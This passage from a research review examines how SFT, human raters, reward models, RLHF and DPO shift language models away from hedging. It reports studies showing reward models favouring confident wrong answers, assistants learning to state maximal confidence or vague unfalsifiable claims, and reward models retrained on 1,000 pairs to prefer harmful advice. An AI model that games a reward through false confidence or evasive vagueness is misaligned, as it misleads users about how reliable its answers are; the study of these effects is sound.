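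The follow-up weakens Gekhman and colleagues' result as evidence for the imitation argument, because interference can make a model lose the fact about Milan whatever the tone of its training answers. But interference doesn't explain why the model then outputs "Greece" instead of "I'm not sure". The experiments by Kang and colleagues are better evidence on that question.

The damage also seems smaller in ordinary SFT. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, its accuracy on facts it had known ended only 2.6 points below where it started, though 7.4 points below its peak. Developers can also choose examples that fit what the model knows, which Gekhman and colleagues say Meta did for Llama 3.

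### Which words change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined full answers from ordinary assistants, which neither line of experiments did. They checked where an assistant's choice of tokens departs from that of its base model. They had the assistant answer a question, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and looked up how highly it ranked the assistant's token. They called a position "unshifted" if the base model ranked that token first, "marginal" if second or third, and "shifted" if lower.

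Across 1,000 examples, 77.7% of token positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "Here", "However", "sorry" and "Remember". Words that carried facts usually ranked first in both models. In an answer about the Chihuahua, for instance, the breed's name, weight and length were nearly all at unshifted positions. The models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

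Hedges and disclaimers are the kind of words that changed most. Several of the shifted tokens, such as "However" and "cannot", often introduce caution, so post-training evidently adds some careful language. Early positions also matter, because "I think" usually opens a sentence. Changing a few tokens can make a tentative answer sound certain without changing its facts.

However, the method is poor at detecting hedges that have disappeared. Suppose a base model begins 50% of its answers with "The" and 30% with "I", as in "I think", while the assistant begins 99% with "The". The hedged openings have almost vanished, but the position counts as unshifted because "The" is the most likely first word for both models. Hedging can therefore drop a lot even when the share of shifted tokens is low.

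In two of the study's three model pairs, the tuned model had gone through SFT without RLHF, and its frequently shifted tokens resembled those of the RLHF-trained Llama 2 chat model. SFT alone can evidently produce much of an assistant's manner. Lin and colleagues also got base models to write like assistants by prompting them with a general instruction and three examples in the right style. This suggests that SFT partly selects a tone the base model could already produce. All the pairs were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023.

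Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training mainly teaches style. Gekhman and colleagues disagree. In their experiments, training on facts that the base model got right only some of the time raised accuracy on similar facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts. The choice of examples affected how well the model used its knowledge, even though the answers had the same format.

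### When another model writes the examples

When language models write the SFT examples, as they mostly did for Tülu 3, the model being trained (the student) imitates a teacher with different gaps in its knowledge. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to make things up more often, because it lacks some of the facts behind those answers. Goldberg added that the student may also learn to decline questions it could answer, because the teacher declined them.

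There is little direct evidence that student models copy a teacher's hedging words, but *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) offers related evidence from numerical confidence scores. It trains versions of Qwen3-14B to imitate scores from different sources, including a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations), agreement among sampled answers, and the original model's own stated confidence. Each student's scores followed those of its source. In the quarter of cases where the original model's stated confidence differed most from the probe's score, the student trained on the probe stayed within 0.16 of the probe's score, while the student trained on stated confidence was 0.59 away.

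The students also learned the errors in the scores they were trained on. On 13.4% of questions, agreement among samples was far lower than the probe's score and underestimated accuracy by 0.38. The student trained on agreement made the same error. These students started from the same model that supplied the scores, so the results may not hold when a small student is trained on scores from a much larger teacher.

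A student can also become surer than its teacher. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports this for ten small students of GPT-2, which learned from one sampled answer per biomedical question. A single sample doesn't show how much the teacher's answers vary, and the students' own answers varied too little. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), students that learned only from the teacher's most likely token were overconfident when the teacher was small, but became underconfident in their low-confidence predictions when the teacher was larger. Both results concern probabilities, so they don't show whether the students' wording also became surer.

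If students do copy hedging words from their teachers, it will be harder to tell which training stage causes a change. A teacher that has been through RLHF could pass its tone on to a student that has had only SFT. Researchers comparing the student's checkpoints would then attribute the change to SFT, although it came from the teacher's RLHF.

### How much of the shift comes from SFT?

In the GPT-3 comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the SFT model still used more hedges than boosters. Imitation can easily produce this result, because it moves the model's tone towards that of the training examples, whether or not those examples sound sure. People who write careful answers may hedge occasionally but rarely use boosters such as "definitely".

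The result doesn't rule out a large fall in hedging during SFT. Even if SFT had turned most of the base model's hedged answers into plain ones, the few remaining hedges could still have outnumbered the boosters. Because the style of examples strongly affects a model, SFT probably accounts for much of the shift from forum talk to plain answers, at least when its examples are mostly plain, but nobody appears to have measured how much.

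SFT is a weaker explanation when a model's answers sound surer than its fine-tuning examples, as with the surplus of boosters in Zhou and colleagues' RLHF model. Imitating examples does not push a model to sound surer than they do, whereas a reward for sounding sure would.

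## Do human raters and reward models prefer decisive answers?

Human raters choose hedged texts slightly less often than unhedged ones, and reward models penalise hedges much more heavily. There is little evidence that either prefers boosters. In the data Zhou and colleagues analysed for *Relying on the Unreliable*, raters also chose texts with boosters slightly less often than plain texts. Both seem to favour plain statements, which readers already interpret as confident.

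### Hedges in the preference data

Zhou and colleagues searched four public preference datasets for hedges and boosters to find out why RLHF-trained models used so many boosters. The datasets were OpenAI's comparisons of web-researched answers, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data, and a synthetic set of instructions and answers. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Boosters appeared in 2.95% of the rejected texts and 2.72% of the chosen ones.

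Both differences were statistically significant but small. Every pair contains one chosen and one rejected text, so raters chose half of all texts. By the percentages above, they chose 47% of the texts with a hedge (4.47 / (4.47 + 5.02) = 0.47) and 48% of the texts with a booster.

The team also compared the kinds of text in pairs. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than boosted ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty and have no bias towards certainty. The three figures aren't fully consistent, though, because if raters prefer plain texts to both other kinds by the same margin, they should choose hedged and boosted texts about equally often. The 8% gap may be less reliable than it looks, since few texts contain any marker and each figure comes from different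 pairs.

The hedges may not have caused the rejections either, because hedged answers are often worse in other ways. When Zhou and colleagues gave assistants multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers with boosters were right, compared with 32% of the answers with hedges. A rater who knew nothing about the subject would often have picked the better answer by avoiding hedged ones. To measure the effect of the hedge, a researcher needs two answers that are otherwise identical.

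### How one reward model scores a marker

Zhou and colleagues came closer to such a test with a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, trained on these four datasets. They used it to score 183 pairs, each made up of a question about a country's capital and a reply that consisted only of an opening such as "I think it's". The replies used 30 openings that were common in assistants' answers. The table shows the scores alongside the results of their experiment with human readers.

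| Opening | Readers who relied on it | Mean reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.3% | 4.03 |
| Booster | 89.4% | 0.82 |
| Hedge | 9.5% | −1.86 |

Readers relied on plain and boosted openings about equally, but the reward model scored plain openings far higher. A single score means little, but the usual way of training reward models gives a meaning to the difference between two scores. It assumes that a rater prefers answer *A* to answer *B* with this probability:

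$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The average plain opening scores 3.21 points above the average boosted one, which gives a 96% probability that the plain opening is preferred. Boosters score 2.68 points above hedges, which gives a 94% probability that the booster is preferred.

The reward model's preferences are far more lopsided than the raters' choices, but the two are hard to compare. Real pairs of texts differ in many ways, and a single "I think" may matter little compared with the rest of the answer. The reward model also scored fragments that didn't name a city. Such replies are probably rare in its training data, so its scores for complete answers could be less extreme.

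### Why would assistants use more boosters?

Training an assistant to score highly with this reward model should produce plain statements, yet Zhou and colleagues found more boosters than hedges after RLHF. The low score for hedges explains why they become rarer, but boosters scored well below plain statements and should have become rarer too.

The wording of the prompts may explain this. Several included an instruction for the assistant to state its certainty "by using a hedge or a booster". A plain statement breaks that instruction, so an assistant that follows it must use one or the other, and boosters scored higher than hedges.

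The published counts fit this explanation fairly well. The assistants rarely used a marker when the prompt contained only the question, so they did default to plain statements. When the prompt asked for a marker but not for reasoning, 24% of answers contained boosters and 15% contained hedges. When it also asked for step-by-step reasoning, 24% contained boosters and 20% contained hedges.

But when the prompts asked only for a marker, most of the assistants' answers had neither a hedge nor a booster. 29% had no marker, and about another third had a marker that counted as neither, since at most 39% had a booster or a hedge. Zhou and colleagues describe a middle group of "weakened strengtheners", which some readers relied on and others didn't.

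OpenAssistant's reward model is also only a stand-in, since the assistants came from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and there is no indication that any of these companies trained them with it. Zhou and colleagues also gave the reward model the question without the instruction to use a marker. If they had included the instruction, plain statements might have scored lower than boosters. Repeating the scoring with the instruction would test the explanation directly, as would counting markers in answers to ordinary questions before and after RLHF. For now, the forced choice is the simplest explanation of how penalizing hedges could lead to a surplus of boosters.

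### Errors are harder to spot in assertive text

Raters may also favour assertive answers because they don't notice what is wrong with them. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this by changing the tone of answers.

They first measured how much each type of error affected a rater's overall opinion. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten types of error, while another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by their own standards. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most. Factual errors also lowered them, but by much less.

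For the main experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected 1,500 texts from five models. They added a hidden instruction to some prompts, telling the model to answer "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to sound authoritative and persuasive, or to use simple or complex language. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the texts' quality, marked errors and rated assertiveness. Because the instructions could change the actual number of errors, the researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. They left out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of texts when models were told to sound uncertain.

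| Tone the model was asked for | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed many errors in every condition, despite instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the uncertain texts, but fewer than a tenth as many in the assertive texts. They reported the fewest errors in the texts where the researchers found the most. The pattern was similar for texts that misrepresented information in the prompt.

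The researchers' own error rates are rough estimates. If they spread their 300 examples evenly over the five conditions, each rate rests on about 60 texts, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% comes from fewer than ten texts. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Some of the difference in real errors may come from length, since Hosking and colleagues observed that the uncertain texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The gap between the two groups of checkers is still wide, and it suggests how preference data could reward false confidence without any rater wanting that.

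Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. As Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high ratings, because good answers may come across as assertive. The wording of the task makes this more likely, since crowdworkers judged how "assertive and persuasive" a text was, and better texts are usually more persuasive.

The instruction to sound uncertain also changed the content of some answers. It told the model to write as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, and some models responded as if they really were. When asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command 52B replied that it didn't know much about it and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater who marks this down is penalising a failure to answer the question. A hedged reply such as "I think you need about 500 grams of sloes" would at least have been an answer.

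Hosking and colleagues also suggest that RLHF may increase assertiveness more than quality. Their evidence is that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. But the two models have different base models and sizes, and Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores, though with a different method. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and say that a proper test would need models with equivalent base models.

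### Right answers that lose to wrong ones

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested hedging in a more controlled way than the preference data allowed. They took multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks and wrote each answer in two ways. The direct version was "The answer is" followed by the answer, while the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They compared the scores that five reward models gave the two versions.

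The researchers argue that a good reward model should rank direct right answers highest, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers. The models departed from this order in two places. They usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged, and they often scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks. The "hedge penalty" is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't.

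| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer without the hedge | Hedged right answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedge penalty | Hedge penalty after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

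When both answers were direct, the reward models favoured the right one about 66% of the time. When only the right answer was hedged, this fell to about 44%, an average drop of 22.6 percentage points, so they favoured the wrong answer more often than not.

The OpenAssistant model, which Zhou and colleagues had examined, had the smallest penalty of the five, partly because its accuracy was close to guessing and had little room to fall. But it also preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer more often than the newer models did. Skywork Llama 8B, which led a standard benchmark for reward models at the time of the study, did so only about one time in 20. Reward models have become much better at recognising good answers, but they have not come to favour hedging more.

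The one exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers, where it preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time. For right answers, it preferred the direct version 85% of the time when it had ranked the right answer first, but only 24% of the time when it hadn't. Elsewhere, the preference for directness usually had little to do with whether the model ranked the right answer first. On MMLU, for example, Skywork Llama 8B preferred the direct version 99.7% of the time when it did and 98.6% when it didn't.

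The main limitation is that Fein and colleagues tested only one hedge, and a rather heavy one. "Probably" might lower an answer's score much less. The hedged version is also seven words longer than the direct one, and the newer reward models penalised wordy answers in another of the study's tests, so part of the penalty could be for length. Testing the direct answer with seven extra words that expressed no doubt would have helped to separate the effect of length from the effect of hedging.

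### Removing the penalty

Fein and colleagues also reduced the penalty without retraining the reward models. A reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, the vector **h**, and typically computes its score as a weighted sum of those numbers, *r* = **w** · **h**. The researchers averaged this vector over hedged answers, averaged it over direct ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to length one, the difference gives a direction **p** that roughly represents hedging. They then removed the part of each answer's vector that lies along this direction:

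$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The corrected score follows from putting **h**′ into the weighted sum:

$$r' = r - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p})$$

The size of the correction depends on how strongly the answer registers as hedged (**p** · **h**) and how much the model's score depends on that direction (**w** · **p**). If the score doesn't depend on hedging, the correction is zero.

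The average penalty fell to nearly zero in all five models. In most cases the corrected models still preferred direct answers when they ranked the right answer first and leaned towards hedged ones when they didn't, as they should. There were exceptions on mathematics questions, where Skywork Qwen 8B, for instance, still preferred the direct version 61% of the time when its ranking was wrong.

The correction did little harm to the reward models' general quality. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models recognise better answers, stayed at 70.1%. Fein and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty was expressed in RewardBench 2 answers on which the original and corrected models disagreed. The answers that the corrected models preferred expressed more uncertainty. The correction therefore carries over to other kinds of text, although this check can't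 show whether the extra hedges were in the right places. The researchers didn't train an assistant with a corrected reward model, so the effect on an assistant's wording is unknown.

The same study looked at stated confidence, where reward models' preferences for "low", "medium" or "high" matched correctness only modestly at best.

### Vague answers can sound sure

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that reward models, and assistants acting as judges in place of human raters, favour vague answers more than people do, which seems to be the opposite of a preference for decisive answers.

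In one study, researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to 100 questions, most of them about research on language technology. One version was vague, making many broad claims, and the other went into detail on a few points. Four reward models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time on average, and disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs. Three judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also chose vague answers much more often than people did. Three of the researchers rated the answers for this part of the study because the questions needed expert knowledge. They agreed with each other fairly well, but they knew the purpose of the study and may value detail more than most users do.

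Vagueness is different from hedging, however. A vague answer gives little information, while a hedged answer may make a precise claim without fully committing to it. The researchers' example of a vague answer, that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", contains no hedge. An answer can be vague, hedged, both or neither, as these invented answers about the capital of Côte d'Ivoire show.

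| | Without a hedge | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "The capital is Yamoussoukro." | "I think the capital is Yamoussoukro." |
| Vague | "Côte d'Ivoire has several important cities." | "Côte d'Ivoire may have several important cities." |

A reward model can favour vague answers and still penalise hedges. This would push an assistant towards answers that sound sure but can hardly be wrong, the lower left of the table. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims escape penalties because raters find them harder to prove false. If so, an assistant could learn to avoid commitment by being vague instead of hedging, which wouldn't show up in a count of hedges.

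The results on judges show that assistants and people can prefer different styles. But the pairs differed in vagueness, not hedging, so the results don't show how a judge treats "I think". Testing that would require running tests like the one by Fein and colleagues on judges as well.

### Preferences can change with the data

Changing a reward model's training data can change which answers it prefers. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained a reward model on 1,000 extra pairs of answers in which the rejected answer had been made vaguer. Its preference for vague answers fell by about 30 percentage points, and its disagreement with the human raters fell by about 23 points.

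Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, show that a small dataset can greatly change which answers a reward model prefers. They took two of the Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested and trained each on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, with the harmful answer marked as preferred. Before training, the Llama-based model never preferred the harmful answer in their test. After training on medical advice, it did so in 88% of pairs, including in areas such as law and sport that were absent from the training data. The researchers aimed to match the answers in each pair for length and hedging, so the experiment doesn't measure whether training can change how a model scores hedges. But if 1,000 pairs can reverse such a strong preference, a dataset whose preferred answers hedge more could plausibly make hedges score higher.

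Such training can have side effects. For comparison, Puri and Prakash trained the same model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the politer one was preferred. Preferring politeness was harmless in itself, but the model's average margin in favour of sound advice over harmful advice shrank from 37 points to 3, and it now scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of pairs. A developer who trained a reward model to score hedged answers higher would need to check what else the training had changed.

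Raters' preferences aren't fixed either, because developers can tell raters to value caution, as OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers. The 47% figure from the four datasets is an average over whatever instructions those raters had.

### Do raters reward confidence over truth?

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, makes the strongest claim about these preferences. He argues that raters reward confident, fluent answers and penalise admissions of uncertainty, so RLHF produces models indifferent to truth. In his account, truth "carries no gradient" in RLHF, meaning that an answer gets no reward for being true. He takes the idea of indifference to truth from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that liars must keep track of the truth to hide it, while bullshitters don't care about it.

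The essay supports this with examples and earlier research, but some of this evidence is weak. In one example, a chatbot gives the exact time in Tokyo and then, when challenged, says it has no access to a clock. A model could learn to make such unjustified assertions by imitating confident examples during SFT, even if raters didn't favor them. DeVilling also cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to those of physicians. As he notes, the study didn't separately assess accuracy, so it can't show that the evaluators valued confidence over truth.

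Accuracy does affect how reward models and human raters score answers. When both answers were direct, the four newer reward models in the study by Fein and colleagues preferred the correct one between 59% and 76% of the time on average. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, human raters gave slightly lower marks to texts with factual errors. Raters also don't seem to simply reward confidence, since they didn't favour boosters in the datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched.

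The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that truth and directness both raise an answer's score and directness can outweigh truth. In the tests of reward models, a heavily hedged right answer lost to a direct wrong one slightly more than half the time. The best evidence on human raters is that they overlook errors in assertive text, which would lead them to reward false confidence by mistake. None of these studies asked people whether they preferred a hedged true answer or a direct false one with otherwise the same content, after telling them which was true. Without that comparison, researchers can't distinguish raters who value confidence more than truth from raters who value truth but can't tell which answer is true.

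## How does reinforcement learning turn such a preference into a change of tone?

Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference against hedges into a large drop in hedging, because it trains the assistant towards the highest-scoring answers rather than matching how often raters chose each kind. The size of the drop depends on the difference in score between hedged and unhedged answers, and on how heavily developers penalise the assistant for moving away from its starting point. In the example below, a model that hedged half its answers ends up hedging about one in seven.

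### From a preference to a score

The last section's formula linking two scores to a rater's choice is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Let *P* be the probability that a rater picks a plain answer over a hedged one to the same question, and Δ*r* the gap between their scores. Solving the formula for the gap gives:

$$\Delta r = r_{\text{plain}} - r_{\text{hedged}} = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

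Suppose raters compare answers that differ only in a hedge, and pick the plain one 54.5% of the time and the hedged one 45.5%. This is one way to read the 9% difference that Zhou and colleagues found in public preference data. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly will score the plain answer higher by ln(0.545/0.455), or about 0.18 points.

### Reward against drift

In RLHF, the assistant earns the reward model's score but pays a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as, usually the SFT model. Without the penalty, it could end up writing strange text that happens to exploit errors in the reward model. For a prompt *x*, training looks for the assistant π that maximises:

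$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

The first term is the average score *r*(*x*, *y*) over the answers *y* that the assistant generates. In the second, π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(*y* | *x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)) over the assistant's answers. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number β sets how strongly the assistant is penalized for diverging from the starting model.

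The best possible assistant has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>. Dividing by *Z*(*x*), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to one again.

With only two answers to choose from, *Z*(*x*) drops out of the comparison. If *h*<sub>0</sub> is the share of hedged answers before training and *h* the share afterwards, then:

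$$\frac{1-h}{h} = \frac{1-h_0}{h_0}\,e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

With a gap of 0.18 and β at 0.1, the odds of a plain answer rise by a factor of *e*<sup>1.8</sup>, or about six. A model that used to hedge half its answers goes from even odds to six to one, so it now hedges about 14% of them.

The table shows why training should stop there and not remove the hedges altogether. All the figures compare the trained model with the one that hedged half the time.

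| Share of answers hedged | Gain in average score | Penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14% | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| 0% | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.021 |

Removing the last hedges still raises the average score, but by less than it adds to the penalty.

The result depends heavily on β.

| β | Odds of a plain answer multiplied by | Hedged share, starting from 50% | Hedged share, starting from 10% |
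|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 45.5% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 14% | 1.8% |
| 0.05 | 37 | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 69 million | almost none | almost none |

With β at 1, a model that started at 50% hedges exactly as often as raters chose hedged answers. Any lower value exaggerates their preference, because the raters' odds, 0.545 to 0.455, are raised to the power 1/β. A low sampling temperature exaggerates a model's most likely choices in the same way.

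Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, started β at 0.01 for one model and 0.05 for another. These values can't be compared directly with those in the table, because the effect depends only on the ratio of reward to β. If a reward model's scores are ten times larger, β must also be ten times larger to produce the same effect.

The formula multiplies the odds of hedging by the same factor whether or not the model knows the answer. Suppose a model hedges 80% of its answers to questions it finds hard and 20% of its answers to easy ones. Dividing the odds by six lowers these shares to about 40% and 4%. A uniform preference against hedges therefore makes them rarer but still informative, and in this example a hedge is an even better sign of a hard question than before.

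### What the example leaves out

The calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preference exactly. The OpenAssistant reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested scored plain openings 5.89 points above hedged ones, a gap about 33 times as large as 0.18. With that gap, keeping the hedged share at 14% would require a β of about 3.3. Fein and colleagues found strong penalties for hedging in newer reward models too. Such errors matter more in training than in a one-off test, because training shifts the assistant's answers towards whatever the reward model overrates.

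It also assumes that training reaches the optimum, but developers usually stop earlier. Leng and colleagues trained for one pass over 20,480 prompts, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common RLHF algorithm that makes answers a little more likely when they score better than expected. If a model hedges only one answer in a hundred, PPO has few hedged answers to compare, so the last hedges tend to disappear slowly.

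The two answers in the example differ only in the hedge, but real answers also differ in accuracy, length and detail, which can change the score by far more than 0.18. If these differences are unrelated to hedging and simply add to the score, they slow training but don't change the optimal amount of hedging. If hedged answers are also more often wrong, as they were in Zhou and colleagues' tests, rewarding accuracy will reduce hedging even if the reward model doesn't penalize the hedge itself.

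### DPO and its widening margins

DPO has the same optimum in theory. Rearranging the formula for the best assistant gives the score that each answer must have had:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Apart from the last term, the score measures how much more likely training has made the answer. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same question. This is why Leng and colleagues can treat a DPO-trained assistant as an implicit reward model. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one pair:

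$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]$$

Here *y*<sub>c</sub> is the chosen answer, *y*<sub>r</sub> is the rejected one, and *m* is the margin between them. If a dataset contained the same pair of answers a thousand times, with the plain one chosen 545 times, the average loss would be lowest at a margin of 0.18. With β at 0.1, that margin corresponds to the same sixfold shift as in RLHF.

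A real dataset usually contains each pair only once, with one label, so it doesn't show that 45.5% of raters would have chosen the other answer. The loss for the pair is 0.69 at a margin of zero, 0.61 at 0.18, 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. It keeps falling as the margin widens but never reaches zero. With β at 0.1, a margin of 2 means the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of about 485 million.

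Hedges won't necessarily disappear as the margins widen. If hedging were the only difference the model could learn from, the pairs in which the hedged answer won would counteract the others, and the margin would settle near 0.18. But a large model can learn to recognise individual pairs and widen nearly every margin at once, even where the hedged answer won, so the effect on hedging in new answers is hard to predict from the loss alone. DPO also has no separate penalty computed on answers the assistant generates, so developers limit the drift mainly through β, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

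### What PPO did to stated confidence

Leng and colleagues studied both the reward model's preference and its effect on the trained assistant. They had models state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, which is easier to score than hedges. First they compared two assistants, one trained with PPO and one with DPO, to the SFT models they were trained from, using questions that require common sense. The SFT models gave a range of confidence scores, while the trained assistants mostly gave high ones.

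To find the cause, the team took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 2" to the end of each answer. The number was chosen at random, from 0 to 3 for low confidence and from 7 to 10 for high. When two answers differed only in this line, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even for the worse answers. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse one high, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the added lines.

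The team then used PPO to train the SFT versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested the resulting models on six sets of questions. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama3-8B's stated confidence when it answered without reasoning first. In the "PPO with confidence prompts" version, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, and the ordinary reward model scored the responses. PPO-M and PPO-C are the team's two corrected methods.

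| Questions | SFT | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
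| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but this model's calibration error fell on four of the six sets, and on five when the model reasoned before answering. Mistral's direct answers fit the claim better. Their calibration error rose on five sets, though never by more than 0.02.

This is probably because accuracy rose as well. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives the average confidence. On TruthfulQA, this sum rose from 87% in the SFT model to 89% after ordinary PPO. It rose on all six sets, with and without reasoning, but mostly by only one or two points. Ordinary PPO made Llama3-8B state slightly higher confidence, but gains in accuracy often offset the increase.

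The version with confidence prompts is much stronger evidence for the mechanism. By the same calculation, its average stated confidence was at least 98.8% on every set and close to 100% on most, so the model had evidently learned to answer "10" almost every time. Ordinary PPO never asked for a confidence score during training, so the reward model's preference could affect such scores only indirectly. When the model wrote scores and was rewarded for them during training, that preference determined the scores almost completely.

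### Two corrections

PPO-M changes the reward model. The team fine-tuned it on pairs of identical answers that differed only in stated confidence. For answers that raters had chosen, the version with high confidence should win, and for rejected answers the one with low confidence should. The loss for each chosen answer *c* and rejected answer *r* is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\bigl(R(c,\text{high}) - R(c,\text{low})\bigr) - \ln\sigma\bigl(R(r,\text{low}) - R(r,\text{high})\bigr)$$

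*R* is the reward model's score and σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). The method doesn't require a set of known correct answers, but it assumes that the answers raters choose deserve confidence, and raters sometimes choose wrong answers.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining answer, and compares that score with a running average:

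$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here *r̂* is the answer's score without the statement, *r̄* is the running average, and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. These invented values show the effect when the running average is 1.0.

| Score without the statement | Stated confidence | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
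| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Stating high confidence raises the reward for a good answer and lowers it for a poor one. But the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence *s*, so an assistant does best to state 10 whenever it expects an above-average score and 0 whenever it expects a below-average one. The formula gives it no reason to state 7 when it has a 70% chance of being right.

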